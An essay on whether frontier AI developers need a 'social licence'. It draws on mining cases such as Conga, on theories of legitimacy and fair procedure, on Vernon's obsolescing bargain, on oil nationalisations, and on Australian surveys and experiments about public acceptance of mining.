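# Public legitimacy and the social licence of frontier AI developers

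## What a social licence is and why AI developers are said to need one

A social licence to operate is the continuing, informal acceptance of a company's activity by the people it affects, as distinct from its legal permits. Mining companies made the term familiar after finding that they could have government approval for a project and still be unable to build it. Academics and, more recently, executives have begun applying the term to artificial intelligence (AI). There is already a body of research on why communities accept some mines and fight others, but it is unclear how much of it applies to companies that build AI models, since most of it concerns people who live next to a mine.

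The Conga mine, in the Andes of northern Peru, shows the difference between the two kinds of permission. Newmont, a US gold producer, planned to spend $4.8 billion there on an open pit for gold and copper. Peru's government approved the environmental impact assessment in 2010, and construction began. The plan was to drain four natural lakes and replace them with reservoirs, which local farmers strongly opposed. After weeks of protest over water, Newmont suspended construction but said the approval had followed years of review and consultation with local communities (Newmont, 2011). The government let the company resume in June 2012, after it pledged reservoirs for the region's farms, according to SMM's *Newmont’s Conga Gold Project Gets Peru Authorization* (2012). A month later, four people died in clashes with the police. Brett Walton of the water-news site Circle of Blue estimated that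 Newmont and its partners had spent $1.7 billion by the end of 2015. In February 2016, Newmont told the US securities regulator that it would not develop Conga "without social acceptance, solid project economics and potentially another partner".

The other two items on that list also matter. The price of copper had fallen by more than half since 2011. In its statement of reserves for 2015, Newmont cited expired operating and construction permits, and doubtful prospects for new ones, as its reasons for no longer counting 6.5 million ounces of Conga gold as reserves. So for several years Newmont had official permission it could not use, but this was no longer true at the very end. Conga is strong evidence that permission and acceptance are different things, but much weaker evidence that losing acceptance is enough by itself to stop a mine, because a higher copper price might have kept Newmont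 trying.

Yates and Horvath (2013), writing about energy and mining projects, contrast a social licence with a regulatory one. A recognised authority issues a regulatory licence at a specific time and usually defines its scope clearly. A social licence is informal, has no basis in law and often comes with conditions, though companies increasingly treat it as a practical necessity. Nobody can look up whether a company has one, and a company that loses it has no office to appeal to.

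Some lawyers and industry writers think this vagueness disqualifies the concept. *Canadian Experience with Social Licence to Operate* makes the complaint most sharply, arguing that the concept has no agreed meaning and threatens the rule of law, because its adherents treat the outcome of a properly authorised legal process as void until some further, undefined public has approved it. Haines, Bice and colleagues (2022), in *Countering Corporate Power Through Social Control*, ask instead whether social pressure can restrain corporate harm as a complement or an alternative to law. The rule-of-law objection is strongest where the legal process is thorough, as it often is for a pipeline or a mine. It applies less to AI, because a good part of what AI companies do needs no legal licence that a social one could undermine. In most places a company needs permits to build a data centre, which houses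 the computers that train and run AI models, but not to train the model itself.

### Where the phrase came from

Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome, is usually credited with coining the phrase "social licence" in 1997. CFJC Today's *How social licence came to dominate the pipeline debate in Canada* repeats this account and includes Cooney's own explanation that a project needs both a government permit and the support of local communities and their allies. Cooney was thinking of mines in developing countries. Opponents of Canadian pipelines later adopted the phrase, and Cooney (2017), in *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*, reminded readers that it had started inside the industry, not among campaigners.

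*Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'* (Vanclay, 2026) shows that Cooney cannot have been the first to use the phrase. Henson Moore, the other common candidate, was not the first either. He used it in a paper-industry magazine in October 1996 and told Vanclay in 2018 that he had not invented it. The earliest use Vanclay found is in a doctoral thesis on colleges by Florence Hamrick, examined in November 1995. A Shell director used the phrase in a speech in June 1996, and that August the head of National Australia Bank warned that Australian banks had only a "tenuous hold" on their social licence. None of them presented the phrase as new or as their own, which suggests that it was already in use.

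Vanclay thinks the term spread from an inquiry into the future of British business that the Royal Society of Arts ran from 1993 to 1995. The inquiry's final report uses "licence to operate" fourteen times, always to mean public confidence rather than a permit. Mark Goyder, who directed the inquiry, told Vanclay that he got the idea in 1992 from Robert Malpas, a former managing director of BP, who said it was in use in the extractive industries. The case against Cooney looks settled because it rests on documents with known dates. Vanclay's alternative is a conjecture that relies on one man's memory of a conversation more than thirty years earlier, and Vanclay admits that the inventor may never be found.

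The dispute has some bearing on AI. People were using the phrase for banks, colleges and chemical plants before 1997, so applying it to a software company is not the stretch it would be if the phrase had been mining jargon. But most of the evidence about how companies win and lose a social licence comes from mining and related industries, which makes the concept difficult to carry over to AI developers.

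### Legitimacy, trust, fairness and expropriation

Writers on social licence use several neighbouring words loosely, and they come apart in practice.

An organisation has legitimacy when the people subject to its power believe that it holds and uses that power rightfully. Trust is willingness to rely on a company because one thinks it is competent, honest and well-meaning. A farmer near Conga could have believed that Newmont's engineers were able to build a good reservoir and still denied that the company had any right to drain the lake, an objection that better engineering would not address.

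Fairness has two parts. Procedural fairness is whether people think a company or government makes decisions fairly, by hearing them, giving reasons and treating them with respect. Distributional fairness is whether people think the benefits and burdens are shared fairly. Vanclay calls these procedural and distributive "justice" and notes that both may be low where a project lacks a social licence.

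Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, shows why it is worth separating distribution from procedure. Data centres there yielded about $1.2 billion in property taxes in fiscal 2026, or 39% of the county's budget, according to Hong (2026), in *Amazon abandons $427 million GW campus data center plan*. Few places have had a larger share of the gains. Yet when George Washington University announced in February 2026 that it had sold its campus in the county, it did not name the buyer, and a student newspaper had to establish that Amazon had bought the site for data centres. After a backlash, Amazon withdrew its plan in October and promised the county about 25 acres of the land. Hong's account does not settle whether the plan failed because generous distribution could not make up for poor procedure. The county already had some 233 data-centre buildings,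 and its chair, Phyllis Randall, simply wanted no more on that property. Amazon's application was also still pending, so unlike Newmont it had not yet won approval.

"Expropriation" has two nearly opposite senses. Perceived expropriation is the belief that a company has taken something that belongs to others, such as land, creative work, jobs or cheap electricity, without consent or fair payment. State expropriation is a government's taking of a company's property or profits, by nationalisation, forced share transfer or special tax. Research on social licence has no settled name for perceived expropriation, but it does discuss the idea. *Is social licence a response to government and market failures* (2020), a literature review, traces disputes to three sources: harm to outsiders, threats to public goods, and the use of socially valuable assets to make private profits. The third is closest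 to perceived expropriation. The two senses may also be linked, since people who think a company has taken what was theirs have a motive to support a government that takes some of it back, but this political hypothesis needs its own evidence.

A company that has lost public acceptance can try to regain it by making concessions. It can be open about what it does and pays, share benefits, or accept oversight by people it does not control. A community benefits agreement is a binding contract in which a developer promises a host community specified benefits or limits.

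### Who could refuse an AI company

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. For a mine, it is fairly easy to say whose acceptance counts, starting with the people who live nearby and drink the water, but a frontier developer has no equivalent local community. Goyder faced a similar problem in 1993 when considering companies in general. His list of the relationships behind a licence to operate, which Vanclay reprints, includes customers, employees, suppliers, regulators, the green movement and investors. For frontier developers, at least six groups have a claim to be counted, and they differ greatly in what they can withhold.

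- **Towns that host data centres** have the most direct hold. Garimella (2026), in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, argues that ordinary people now control something large technology companies need, namely land, zoning and permits, for the first time in twenty years. The hold is on the building, though, and the company that builds it is often not the one that trains the models.
- **Authors of training data**, the text, images and code from which a model learns, can sue or demand payment. They are in a worse position than a village with a road to block, because a developer may have copied their work before they knew of it.
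- **Workers** whose jobs AI may change usually have no dealings with the developer at all. They have to act through employers, unions or elections.
- **Users** can leave, and their custom is easily mistaken for consent. Americans used the products of large technology companies for twenty years without trusting the companies, as Resilience's *Data centers have exposed big tech’s trust deficit* (2026) has it, and a data centre was the first thing they could vote on.
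- **Voters** can elect governments that restrict, tax or take over AI companies. This is slow, and AI competes with everything else on the ballot.
- **The developer's own staff** can resign, refuse work or speak publicly. They are few, but a company that depends on scarce expertise cannot easily replace them.

A town can reject a developer while users keep paying it, and one person may hold different views as an author, a user and a voter. "The" social licence of OpenAI or Anthropic is therefore shorthand for acceptance by several groups, each of which can give or withhold it separately. Vanclay warns that although protest reveals the lack of a licence, the absence of protest does not show that anyone has granted one.

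### How the idea reached AI

By 2019, legal scholars were applying the term to Uber and Facebook. Capasso and Umbrello (2023), in *Big Tech Corporations and AI*, applied it directly to AI. They focus on the companies that then dominated information technology (Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft), and mention OpenAI in a footnote, among initiatives that might help companies, governments and civil society work together. They worry that the dominant companies have moved into public services without public accountability. Amazon's voice assistant, for example, began giving out health advice from Britain's National Health Service. They argue that because everyone else now depends on infrastructure these companies supply, legal compliance is not enough, and the companies should also have to earn acceptance.

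The chapter borrows a three-level model from the mining literature: legitimacy, defined as conformity to norms; credibility, the power to elicit belief; and trust, a willingness to be vulnerable to loss at another's hands. It recommends that companies publish reports monitored by outside bodies and work with policymakers and civil society. It proposes this approach without testing it. The chapter also recommends the social licence as a practice that companies can adopt, whereas Vanclay insists that communities grant it and that companies cannot assert it for themselves. Finally, it cites other scholars' argument that users who value a platform's convenience tend to oppose regulation of it. Conga had no comparable group of users. A frontier developer may have the support of many people who would miss its product, and a theory based on mining barely accounts for them.

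Executives came to the idea through concern about AI's electricity use. At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Larry Fink of the investment company BlackRock that AI had to do something useful for people and communities. TechRadar's *Microsoft CEO urges AI developers 'to get to a point'* quotes him as saying that otherwise "we will quickly lose even the social permission to take something like energy" and turn it into tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. Microsoft has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, so the warning came from inside the business. It was limited to AI's benefits, which Nadella proposed to judge by better results in health, education, public services and business competitiveness, and did not cover who gets a hearing or whether anyone may refuse.

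In *Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence*, a 2026 article on the Forum's website, Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes define the licence as informal public approval that an industry earns through transparency, accountability, accessibility and demonstrable value. They describe host communities as "stakeholders with leverage" and propose stable electricity prices, careful use of water, routes into jobs and better local infrastructure. These are sensible responses to objections about the buildings, but Bapna, in *Reforming Data Centers and AI for People and Planet*, attributes the backlash both to frustration with how companies build data centres and to growing distrust of the AI that the centres power. If Bapna is right, a town could get all four remedies and still reject a data centre.

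All of these writers assume that public disapproval can stop an AI company, or at least slow it down. *Big Tech's charm offensive to get data centres built* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that local opposition stalled $130 billion of US data-centre projects in three months. But these delays may not slow the developers themselves, because a stalled project could go ahead later or move to another county, and the developer could keep training models elsewhere in the meantime.

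If public disapproval does constrain companies, the next question is which concessions restore acceptance. Openness, benefit sharing and independent oversight have all long been used in oil and mining, and companies have reason to prefer whichever burdens them least.

Another question is how a loss of public acceptance affects safety governance, meaning the company policies, outside checks and laws intended to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In a legitimacy crisis, so many people reject an industry's right to act that its rules, permits or ownership come into question. Governments may then finally pass strict safety laws. They may equally ban new data centres or impose a special tax, which would respond to public anger without changing how safe the models are.

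## Theories of how public consent is won, lost and renegotiated

A company that wants to regain public acceptance first has to work out why it lost that acceptance. Residents who expect a data centre to raise their electricity bills have a different complaint from a novelist who thinks a developer stole her books, and a voter may not see why a private company should make such large decisions. Four theories, none of them written about AI, help match remedies to complaints. Mark Suchman, Tom Tyler and the mining consultants Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier wrote about what people believe when they accept an organisation's power. Raymond Vernon wrote about bargaining between companies and governments, where beliefs matter much less than how easily each side can do without the other.

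### Self-interest, approval and habit

Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, divided organisational legitimacy into three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the self-interest of the people judging the organisation. Moral legitimacy rests on their view that it is doing the right thing, whether or not they benefit. Cognitive legitimacy exists when people understand what an organisation is and take it for granted. Reinecke, van Bommel and Spicer describe cognitive legitimacy as subconscious, in that people place the organisation in a category they already have without evaluating it.

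An AI developer could have any of these kinds of legitimacy without the others. Someone who pays for a chatbot because it saves an hour a day gives the company pragmatic legitimacy, which will probably last until a rival is cheaper. A free subscription would not answer the novelist's objection, which is moral, and might insult her. The theory predicts that a concession works only on the kind of objection it addresses, and that a company with many satisfied customers can badly misjudge how secure it is.

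A company has cognitive legitimacy when people take it for granted. AI companies could gain this without being understood. Few people know how a company trains a model, but many may soon take AI for granted because it comes with their office software, and they could then stop questioning the companies that make it. This would benefit the companies, but it would be a poor form of consent, because people who cannot imagine an alternative have not agreed to anything.

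### The ladder from rejection to identification

Thomson and Boutilier's 2011 model is the source of the levels of legitimacy, credibility and trust that Capasso and Umbrello applied to big technology companies. At the lowest level, a community withholds or withdraws the licence. A company gains legitimacy by engaging with people according to local norms, and the community then accepts the project, meaning that it tolerates it. The company gains credibility by formally negotiating who is responsible for what, and the community moves from acceptance to approval. At the highest level, the two sides trust each other after working and taking risks together, and residents identify with the project and feel that it is partly theirs.

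The order of the steps matters most when a company is choosing concessions. On this theory, a developer that offers a town a new school before residents accept its right to be there has taken the steps in the wrong order, and residents may well see the school as a bribe. The theory also predicts that a company will lose the goodwill it has won at the higher steps if the lower ones fail.

AI users probably do not climb the ladder in this order. A programmer may show a willingness to be vulnerable by letting an AI system rewrite a company's software, yet believe that the system's developer had no right to train it on other people's code. The ladder has no place for this combination of trust without legitimacy. The model fits the data-centre town much better, because the town deals with one company over one site and has something to negotiate about.

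### Fair procedure and unwelcome decisions

Tyler, a psychologist, found that people obey an authority partly because they regard it and its procedures as proper, not only because the outcome suits them. They are more willing to accept a decision that goes against them if they had a chance to speak, the decision-maker seemed neutral and treated them with respect, and somebody explained the reasons in terms they could follow.

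For an AI developer, this is the most convenient of the four theories, because it suggests that a company can gain acceptance without conceding what people ask for. Suppose an illustrator asks a developer to stop using her pictures and the developer refuses. Under this theory, she would resent the refusal less if a person heard her case and answered it than if she received a form letter. The surveys of mining communities examine statistically whether fairness has this effect in practice.

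Good procedure can also make people more comfortable with a policy that ought to worry them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang of how people in China judge government policies. Legality alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made policies seem more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship. Signs of fair treatment, such as respect and a chance to speak, had a larger effect, which supports Tyler. A developer could exploit this effect by holding consultations that never change anything, although Abiri expects such consultations to reduce legitimacy once people see them as theatre.

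### Why good behaviour may not be enough

Fair procedure helps people accept a decision from a body they already think is entitled to make it, but it is less clear that fair procedure can create that entitlement. Abiri, a legal scholar, bases an argument about AI on this gap, separating legitimacy from alignment. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the right objectives and behave safely, whereas legitimacy concerns who had the right to choose those objectives and whether the people living under the system recognise that right. A perfectly benevolent AI system could therefore still face a legitimacy crisis, much as a wise king can face a republican revolt.

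Abiri's main evidence is social media. The platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet people still came to ask why a handful of firms should control who gets seen. But many critics attacked the platforms because they thought them harmful, so this is not a clear case of good performance without legitimacy. The logical point does not depend on the example, but it is an open question how often the public would reject an AI system that behaved well.

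Abiri proposes three principles for regulation. Integration means that rules come from a source the public already regards as entitled to make them, such as a legislature, an agency or an industry code that a regulator supervises. Familiarity means giving rules and reasons in forms that people in a given country know how to use, with plain-language rulebooks and a stable record of changes. Contestation means that someone affected by a decision can challenge it, get an impartial review within a fixed time and obtain a remedy. Familiarity and contestation are close to Tyler's fair procedure. A company could largely achieve these two by itself, but not integration, which requires somebody else to write the rules.

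Abiri uses Meta's Oversight Board to show how far a company can get toward legitimacy on its own. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave the board a charter and a court-like role in reviewing the company's decisions about what users may post, and the board issues reasoned opinions. Abiri accepts that such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary, but argues that they can justify only how Meta moderates speech, not why it should have so much power over speech. The board also depends on Meta to provide data and act on its rulings. Abiri would want a reviewer whose jurisdiction and access to records the company could not take away.

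The same reasoning applies to Anthropic, which trains its Claude models to follow a written "constitution". Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, credits the company with giving the public principles it can debate, but objects that the company chose them. Abiri proposes that citizens help draft a constitution, through hearings and assemblies, that developers would have to use in training every frontier model in the citizens' jurisdiction. A publicly drafted constitution could contain worse safety rules than a company's own, and Abiri says that law is no substitute for safety. If this reasoning is right, an appeals board or a published charter will make particular decisions easier to accept, but will do little to satisfy people who object that they never authorised the company to decide.

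### Critics of the licence and their rivals

A social licence is open to a similar objection, since no identifiable body grants it. Brian Lee Crowley of the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a Canadian think tank, asked where a company could apply for one and which forms to use. Because no issuer sets the licence's terms and dates, a company can claim to have one, its opponents can claim to have withdrawn it, and neither can prove the other wrong.

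Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, make a more damaging criticism of what companies use the idea for. They describe its rise as a response to opposition, from an industry that communities distrusted and that feared for its survival. On this view, a company that talks about its social licence is mostly thinking about risks to itself. It treats a village that does not want a mine as a hazard, like flooding or a fall in the copper price, and aims to reduce that hazard at the lowest cost. Owen and Kemp want the industry to be less defensive and to reconcile its concern with risk with what outsiders expect of it.

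Other critics think the language of social licence itself favours companies. *Constructing the Meaning of Social Licence* (2014) analyses mining companies' sustainability reports and an industry conference, and finds that the texts obscure who is acting and favour processes that preserve existing power relations. Murrey and colleagues (2023) argue from an anti-colonial position that the concept restricts the political futures that affected communities can imagine. If a company asks residents only on what terms they would accept a mine, it has already excluded the option of having no mine. AI developers invite the same suspicion when they decide to build a powerful system and then ask the public how they should build it.

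Defenders have a good answer to the charge of vagueness, because researchers can measure the level of acceptance even though nobody issues a formal licence. Boutilier, Black and Thomson (2012) developed a measure of the social licence and validated it in studies in Australia, Bolivia, Mexico and the United States. In *A Measure of the Social License to Operate*, Boutilier (2017) reduced it to 12 statements with which people agree or disagree, and found that the answers were consistent with one another. This does not answer Owen and Kemp's criticism, however, because Boutilier and colleagues describe the task as measuring "the socio-political risks and opportunities presented by stakeholders", which is very close to what Owen and Kemp complain about.

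Another of Boutilier's arguments is more useful for AI. *How inter-sectoral power relations condition the meaning of the social licence* suggests that writers misunderstand each other because they have different balances of power in mind. Where government dominates, as in a dictatorship, a company needs no social licence because the threat of force replaces local support. Where business dominates, companies can in effect grant the licence to themselves. Where civil society dominates, activists have a veto. This would explain why some critics call the idea a fig leaf and others call it mob rule. An AI developer may face more than one of these situations at once. For example, a county board can stop its data centre, while the people whose work it copied for training data could do nothing to prevent the copying.

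The rival view is that only law and elections can authorise power on this scale. The Centre for Public Impact, writing about disputed projects in Canada, argues that a government accountable to the public should make the final decision, and should follow the public interest without being captured by any one constituency. Elections have an advantage over a social licence because they count people who never attend a meeting. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, reach a similar conclusion by considering trust. They argue that most people cannot inspect the AI systems that affect them or refuse to deal with them, so public distrust will not discipline companies through the market. In their view, people can reasonably trust AI only if they can see regulators enforcing rules on the companies behind it. The argument predates popular chatbots, which people choose to use and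 can abandon, but it still holds for job applicants screened by an AI system.

An elected government can authorise a developer on behalf of its own citizens, but the model will also affect people in other countries, who had no vote. Governments are also not neutral between companies and the public, because they want tax revenue, investment and sometimes the company itself.

### The obsolescing bargain

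Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) explains how a government's position changes after a foreign company has invested. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out the steps. At first the company can choose among several countries, so the host has to offer good terms. Once the company has sunk its money into a mine, it cannot move the mine. Meanwhile the host gains skills and local competitors emerge. The host may also come to think that it gave away too much, especially if profits are higher than expected. The original bargain has then "obsolesced", and the host raises taxes, adds conditions or takes the mine over.

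Suppose a company is considering a mine that would cost $1 billion, and could earn 10% a year by investing the money elsewhere. It will build only if it expects to keep at least $100 million a year. If the mine will earn $200 million a year after running costs and, for simplicity, never wears out, the government can claim at most $100 million of that. After construction, the company could recover only $200 million by closing the mine and selling the machinery. That sum would earn $20 million a year elsewhere, so the company will keep the mine open for anything above $20 million a year, and the government can claim nearly $180 million.

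| Invented example, in millions of dollars | Before construction | After construction |
|---|---|---|
| Money the company could still use elsewhere | 1,000 | 200 |
| Least it will accept each year, at 10% | 100 | 20 |
| Yearly earnings before the government's share | 200 | 200 |
| Most the government can take each year | 100 | 180 |

The gap is $80 million a year. If the government claims all of it, the company will regret building the mine but will keep running it. A company that expects this will not build, and the government will get nothing. Both sides therefore have a reason to look for some protection against the government's later temptation to claim the full amount.

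A company can protect itself by delaying investment and tax payments, because a government has more to lose by breaking the deal while most of that money is still to come. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022), in *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*, examined all the oil majors' assets that began production between 1974 and 1999 and found that investment, production and tax payments came later where property rights were weak. Allies can also protect a company. Eden and colleagues recount how Chile nationalised two American copper companies in 1971. Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got none. Giving the public a stake in AI companies, as some have proposed, might create similar allies.

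The theory has done worse outside mining and oil. Eden and colleagues report that many scholars think it has outlived its usefulness, because companies mostly kept their bargaining power. Eden and colleagues would keep the idea of bargaining but drop the assumption that the company always ends up weaker. In Mexico's car industry, the government was strongest when foreign manufacturers wanted to enter the market, and lost bargaining power once the manufacturers had close ties to local suppliers and customers. Kobrin (1987) concludes in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* that where technology keeps changing and global integration is spreading, bargains obsolesce very slowly and the companies' relative power may even grow.

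### When governments take over oil companies

State expropriation is the extreme case of renegotiation. It seems puzzling at first, because foreign oil companies tend to be more efficient than the state companies that replace them, so a government should do better by taxing them than by replacing them. In a summary of their research for the economics website VoxEU, the economists Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin tried to explain why governments nationalise anyway. They studied 73 oil nationalisations between 1960 and 2002. Most came in the 1970s, when oil prices were very high, and nationalisations almost ceased when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s.

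Their explanation is that a high price makes the immediate gain from seizure large compared with what the government would lose later. Suppose the government and the company split the invented mine's $200 million equally, and that seizing the mine would cost the government $250 million in the long run through lower output and lost investment, after allowing for any later gains. In a normal year, seizure brings in only the company's $100 million, which is less than the government would lose. If a price spike lifts earnings to $700 million for one year, the company's half is $350 million, which exceeds the loss. A tax that rose with the price could collect the windfall and leave the company in place. But somebody would have to hold the government to that tax, and the government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer.

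The model also predicts more seizures where fewer institutions can restrain the government, and the data support both predictions. *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, the published version of the research, extends the period studied to 2006. The results hold when the economists compare each country with itself over time, so they do not merely reflect lasting differences between countries such as Norway and Venezuela. However, the results concern prices and institutions, and do not show that a public that felt robbed pushed its government to act, which would be needed to link perceived expropriation to expropriation by the state.

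Some cases on VoxEU show how a government can use safety or environmental rules as leverage. In December 2006, Shell sold a controlling stake in a Russian oil field to state-controlled Gazprom after an environmental agency threatened to withdraw its licence. The following year, Kazakhstan cited environmental violations when it suspended work on a large field. The violations may have been real, but an AI developer could reasonably fear that a government would use a safety licence in the same way.

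### How far AI developers resemble mines

Applied directly, Vernon's theory predicts that an AI developer will get generous terms until it has spent its billions, and much harsher ones afterwards. This is most plausible for data centres. The building and its grid connection are as fixed as a mine, but the owner can move or resell the computers. Suppose a data centre also costs $1 billion, and its computers could be moved or resold for $600 million. At 10%, the owner would need $60 million a year to stay, so the gap that the host could claim falls from $80 million to $40 million. The gap widens as the computers lose value with age, but the owner then has to decide whether to buy new ones, and the host has to offer attractive terms again.

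Towns also seem to have the most leverage before construction, whereas Vernon expected hosts to be strongest afterwards. His theory assumes that the host wants the investment and the company has plenty of other places to go. If sites with enough land and electricity are scarce, or residents do not want the project, the town's best chance is to refuse permission. It can no longer do that once the building is up, although it gains some power to tax.

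It is much harder to gain leverage over the model itself, since a developer can train the next one elsewhere and copy a finished one between data centres. The developer's most valuable assets also include the knowledge of its staff, who can leave. A national government has more leverage than a town because it controls access to a whole market and can regulate a company wherever its computers are. The example of the Mexican car industry suggests that a government should use this leverage early. Once hospitals, ministries and employers have built their work around a developer's models, switching becomes costly for them, and the bargain could shift in the company's favour.

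The size of the affected public also makes a settlement harder, since no single negotiator represents everyone with a claim on an AI developer. Thomson and Boutilier's ladder is of little help here, because a company cannot build a shared history with several hundred million people as it can with the residents of a valley.

A government that believes it is racing other states for advanced AI will hesitate to burden its own developers and may override local objections on their behalf. It may also refuse to let them move to a rival country, which makes them less mobile than their technology would suggest. The nationalisation model of Guriev and colleagues gives some reason to expect governments to refrain from seizing developers. Much of a frontier developer's value lies in models it has yet to build, and a government that seized the company could lose the people able to build them. Seizure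 would be more tempting if progress slowed while profits stayed high, because the government could take those profits and would lose less if those people left. But the model assumes that governments want revenue, and a government that wanted control of a military technology might seize a developer even at a financial loss.

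## Surveys and experiments on the acceptance of mining

Tyler's theory implies that a company can win acceptance through fair treatment, while many companies' first instinct is to offer jobs and money. Researchers have compared the two approaches for mining, mostly in Australia and at CSIRO, the country's national science agency. They have surveyed people about how fair, beneficial and trustworthy they think mining is, and analysed which of those opinions correlate with accepting it. They have also run experiments, whose results only partly agree with the surveys.

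### Trust as the middle step

*The paths to social licence to operate* (Moffat and Zhang, 2014) reports a longitudinal study that measured residents' attitudes more than once in an Australian mining region. The study examined the mine's negative effects on social infrastructure such as housing and medical care, the quality of residents' contact with company staff, and whether residents thought the staff dealt with them fairly. All three affected acceptance of the mine by changing how trustworthy residents thought the company was.

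Moffat and Zhang reached this result by path analysis. The researcher draws a diagram with an arrow from each supposed cause to its supposed effect, then uses the survey answers to estimate each arrow's strength. This estimate, called a path coefficient, is the change in the effect that goes with a one-unit change in the cause, holding the effect's other causes constant. The unit is usually a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

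If the arrow from fairness to trust has a coefficient of 0.5 and the arrow from trust to acceptance has a coefficient of 0.6, the indirect effect of fairness on acceptance is their product, 0.3. A resident who rates fairness one standard deviation higher should then be 0.3 standard deviations more accepting, through trust. If fairness also has a direct arrow to acceptance with a coefficient of 0.1, its total effect is 0.4.

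The method's weakness is that the researcher chooses which way the arrows point. Without the direct arrow, the diagram in the same example predicts a correlation of 0.3 between fairness and acceptance. If the remaining arrows are reversed, so that people who already accept the mine come to trust the company and therefore judge it to be fair, the diagram predicts the same three correlations. Researchers cannot tell the two diagrams apart from a single survey. Repeated surveys help, because accepting a mine next year cannot change what somebody said about fairness this year. But they don't solve the problem of a resident who has always liked mining and rates the company well every time.

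There is modest evidence from outside the Australian group that the model holds up. In a master's dissertation, *On granting a social license to operate*, Kleene (2020) reproduced it with data that a consultancy project had collected near a mine in southern Portugal. Kleene thought the original measure of impacts was too crude, so he separated good effects from bad ones and found that the good effects had more influence on acceptance.

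*Exploring the effect of procedural fairness on the social license to operate* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) pooled ten studies published between 2008 and 2022. Procedural fairness was associated with greater acceptance overall, though the strength of the association differed between developed and developing countries. It did not differ significantly between mining and other industries. This is weak evidence that the finding applies to AI, because the other industries were also resource developments, and ten studies are too few to rule out a difference between industries. Pooling also doesn't resolve the original surveys' uncertainty about the direction of causation.

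### What whole countries think

National surveys about mining are a closer parallel to AI than a study of one mining region, because most people with a view about AI will never live beside a data centre. For *Understanding the social licence to operate of mining at the national scale*, Zhang, Moffat and colleagues surveyed 5,121 people in Australia, 5,122 in China and 1,598 in Chile. They tested whether acceptance of mining was affected by distributional fairness, procedural fairness and confidence in governance, which is roughly the belief that laws and regulators can hold mining companies to account. All three factors affected acceptance, partly through trust and partly directly, and people in each country rated mining fairly low on them. The strength of the effects differed between countries, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that acceptance depends heavily on context.

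CSIRO's *Chinese attitudes towards mining* reports that the fair distribution of benefits seemed especially important in China for both trust and acceptance. People in every type of region thought the benefits were unfairly shared. The strongest positive predictor of acceptance was financial gain for respondents, their families and the average Chinese person. Jobs and community benefits came next, then regional infrastructure. Environmental damage was the strongest negative predictor.

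People living in China's mining regions were the most accepting of mining, while those in big cities saw the fewest benefits. Perhaps the mining regions had received most of the jobs, or people who dislike mining avoid living there. Whatever the reason, a company that wins over its host towns may still lack acceptance elsewhere.

*A balancing act* (Zhang and Moffat, 2015) reports two Australian studies. In the first, with 210 participants, environmental impact was the main reason for rejecting mining, and participants would not trade this concern against the benefits. The second, with a nationally representative sample of 2,590, largely repeated the result. It also found that confidence in governance moderated the effect of environmental impact, meaning that how far environmental concerns counted against mining depended on whether people thought the government could hold the industry to account.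 In the earlier model, by contrast, trust is an intermediate step through which other factors affect acceptance. If environmental concerns count for less among people with more confidence in governance, as one would expect, then a strict regulator helps a mining company gain acceptance. AI developers that lobby against regulation may be giving up a similar benefit.

Lacey, Jartti and colleagues (2020), in *National level paths to the mining industry's Social Licence to Operate (SLO)*, surveyed 1,091 Finns in 2016. Trust, both kinds of fairness and the capacity of government mattered again, as did the balance of benefits over impacts and resource nationalism, broadly the view that a country's minerals should be under its own control and serve its own people. Resource nationalism is the closest that any of the surveys comes to measuring perceived expropriation. The Finnish survey tests the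 model on a new population, but the team was not wholly new, because Lacey and Moffat had both worked on the three-country survey.

### Letters from an invented mining company

An experiment can show which way causation runs, because the researcher changes one thing and measures what follows. McCrea, Walton and Measham (2018) ran such an experiment for the Australian government, described in *Stakeholder engagement processes for mining projects*. They recruited 1,221 people from regional areas of five mining states through an online panel and asked each to imagine living near a proposed project. Everyone read a letter from the fictitious Nortor Mining Corporation, which wanted to dig or drill near a town called Sanstwel.

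There were four versions of the letter and four resources (iron ore, coal, metals for technology, and coal seam gas), which made 16 conditions. Chance decided who read what. The basic letter described the project and invited the reader to an information session. The other versions added the following:

- **Jobs:** 200 to 400 lasting local jobs, according to "independent economic research", and a boost to the regional economy.
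- **Governance:** a working committee with five residents, two council representatives and two people from the company, which would publish its minutes. The letter also described the state's environmental law, with its heavy penalties, and the public's right to comment on the company's environmental plan.
- **Both:** all of this information together.

Participants then rated the company and the project on seven-point scales. The table gives the effect of adding each kind of information, where "no effect" means no statistically significant change.

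| What people reported | Adding jobs information | Adding governance information |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefits | Rose | No effect |
| Distributional fairness | Rose | No effect |
| Procedural fairness | No effect | Rose |
| Confidence in governance | No effect | Rose |
| Openness and honesty of the company | Rose | Rose |
| Trust in the company | No effect | Rose |
| Perceived negative impacts | No effect | No effect |
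| Acceptance of the project | No effect | Rose |
| Intention to oppose it | No effect | Fell |
| Intention to take part in it | No effect | No effect |

McCrea and colleagues call the effects "small though significant". Combining the two kinds of information had no effect beyond their separate effects. The same governance information had also improved trust and perceptions of fairness in an earlier CSIRO experiment with residents of Australia's capital cities.

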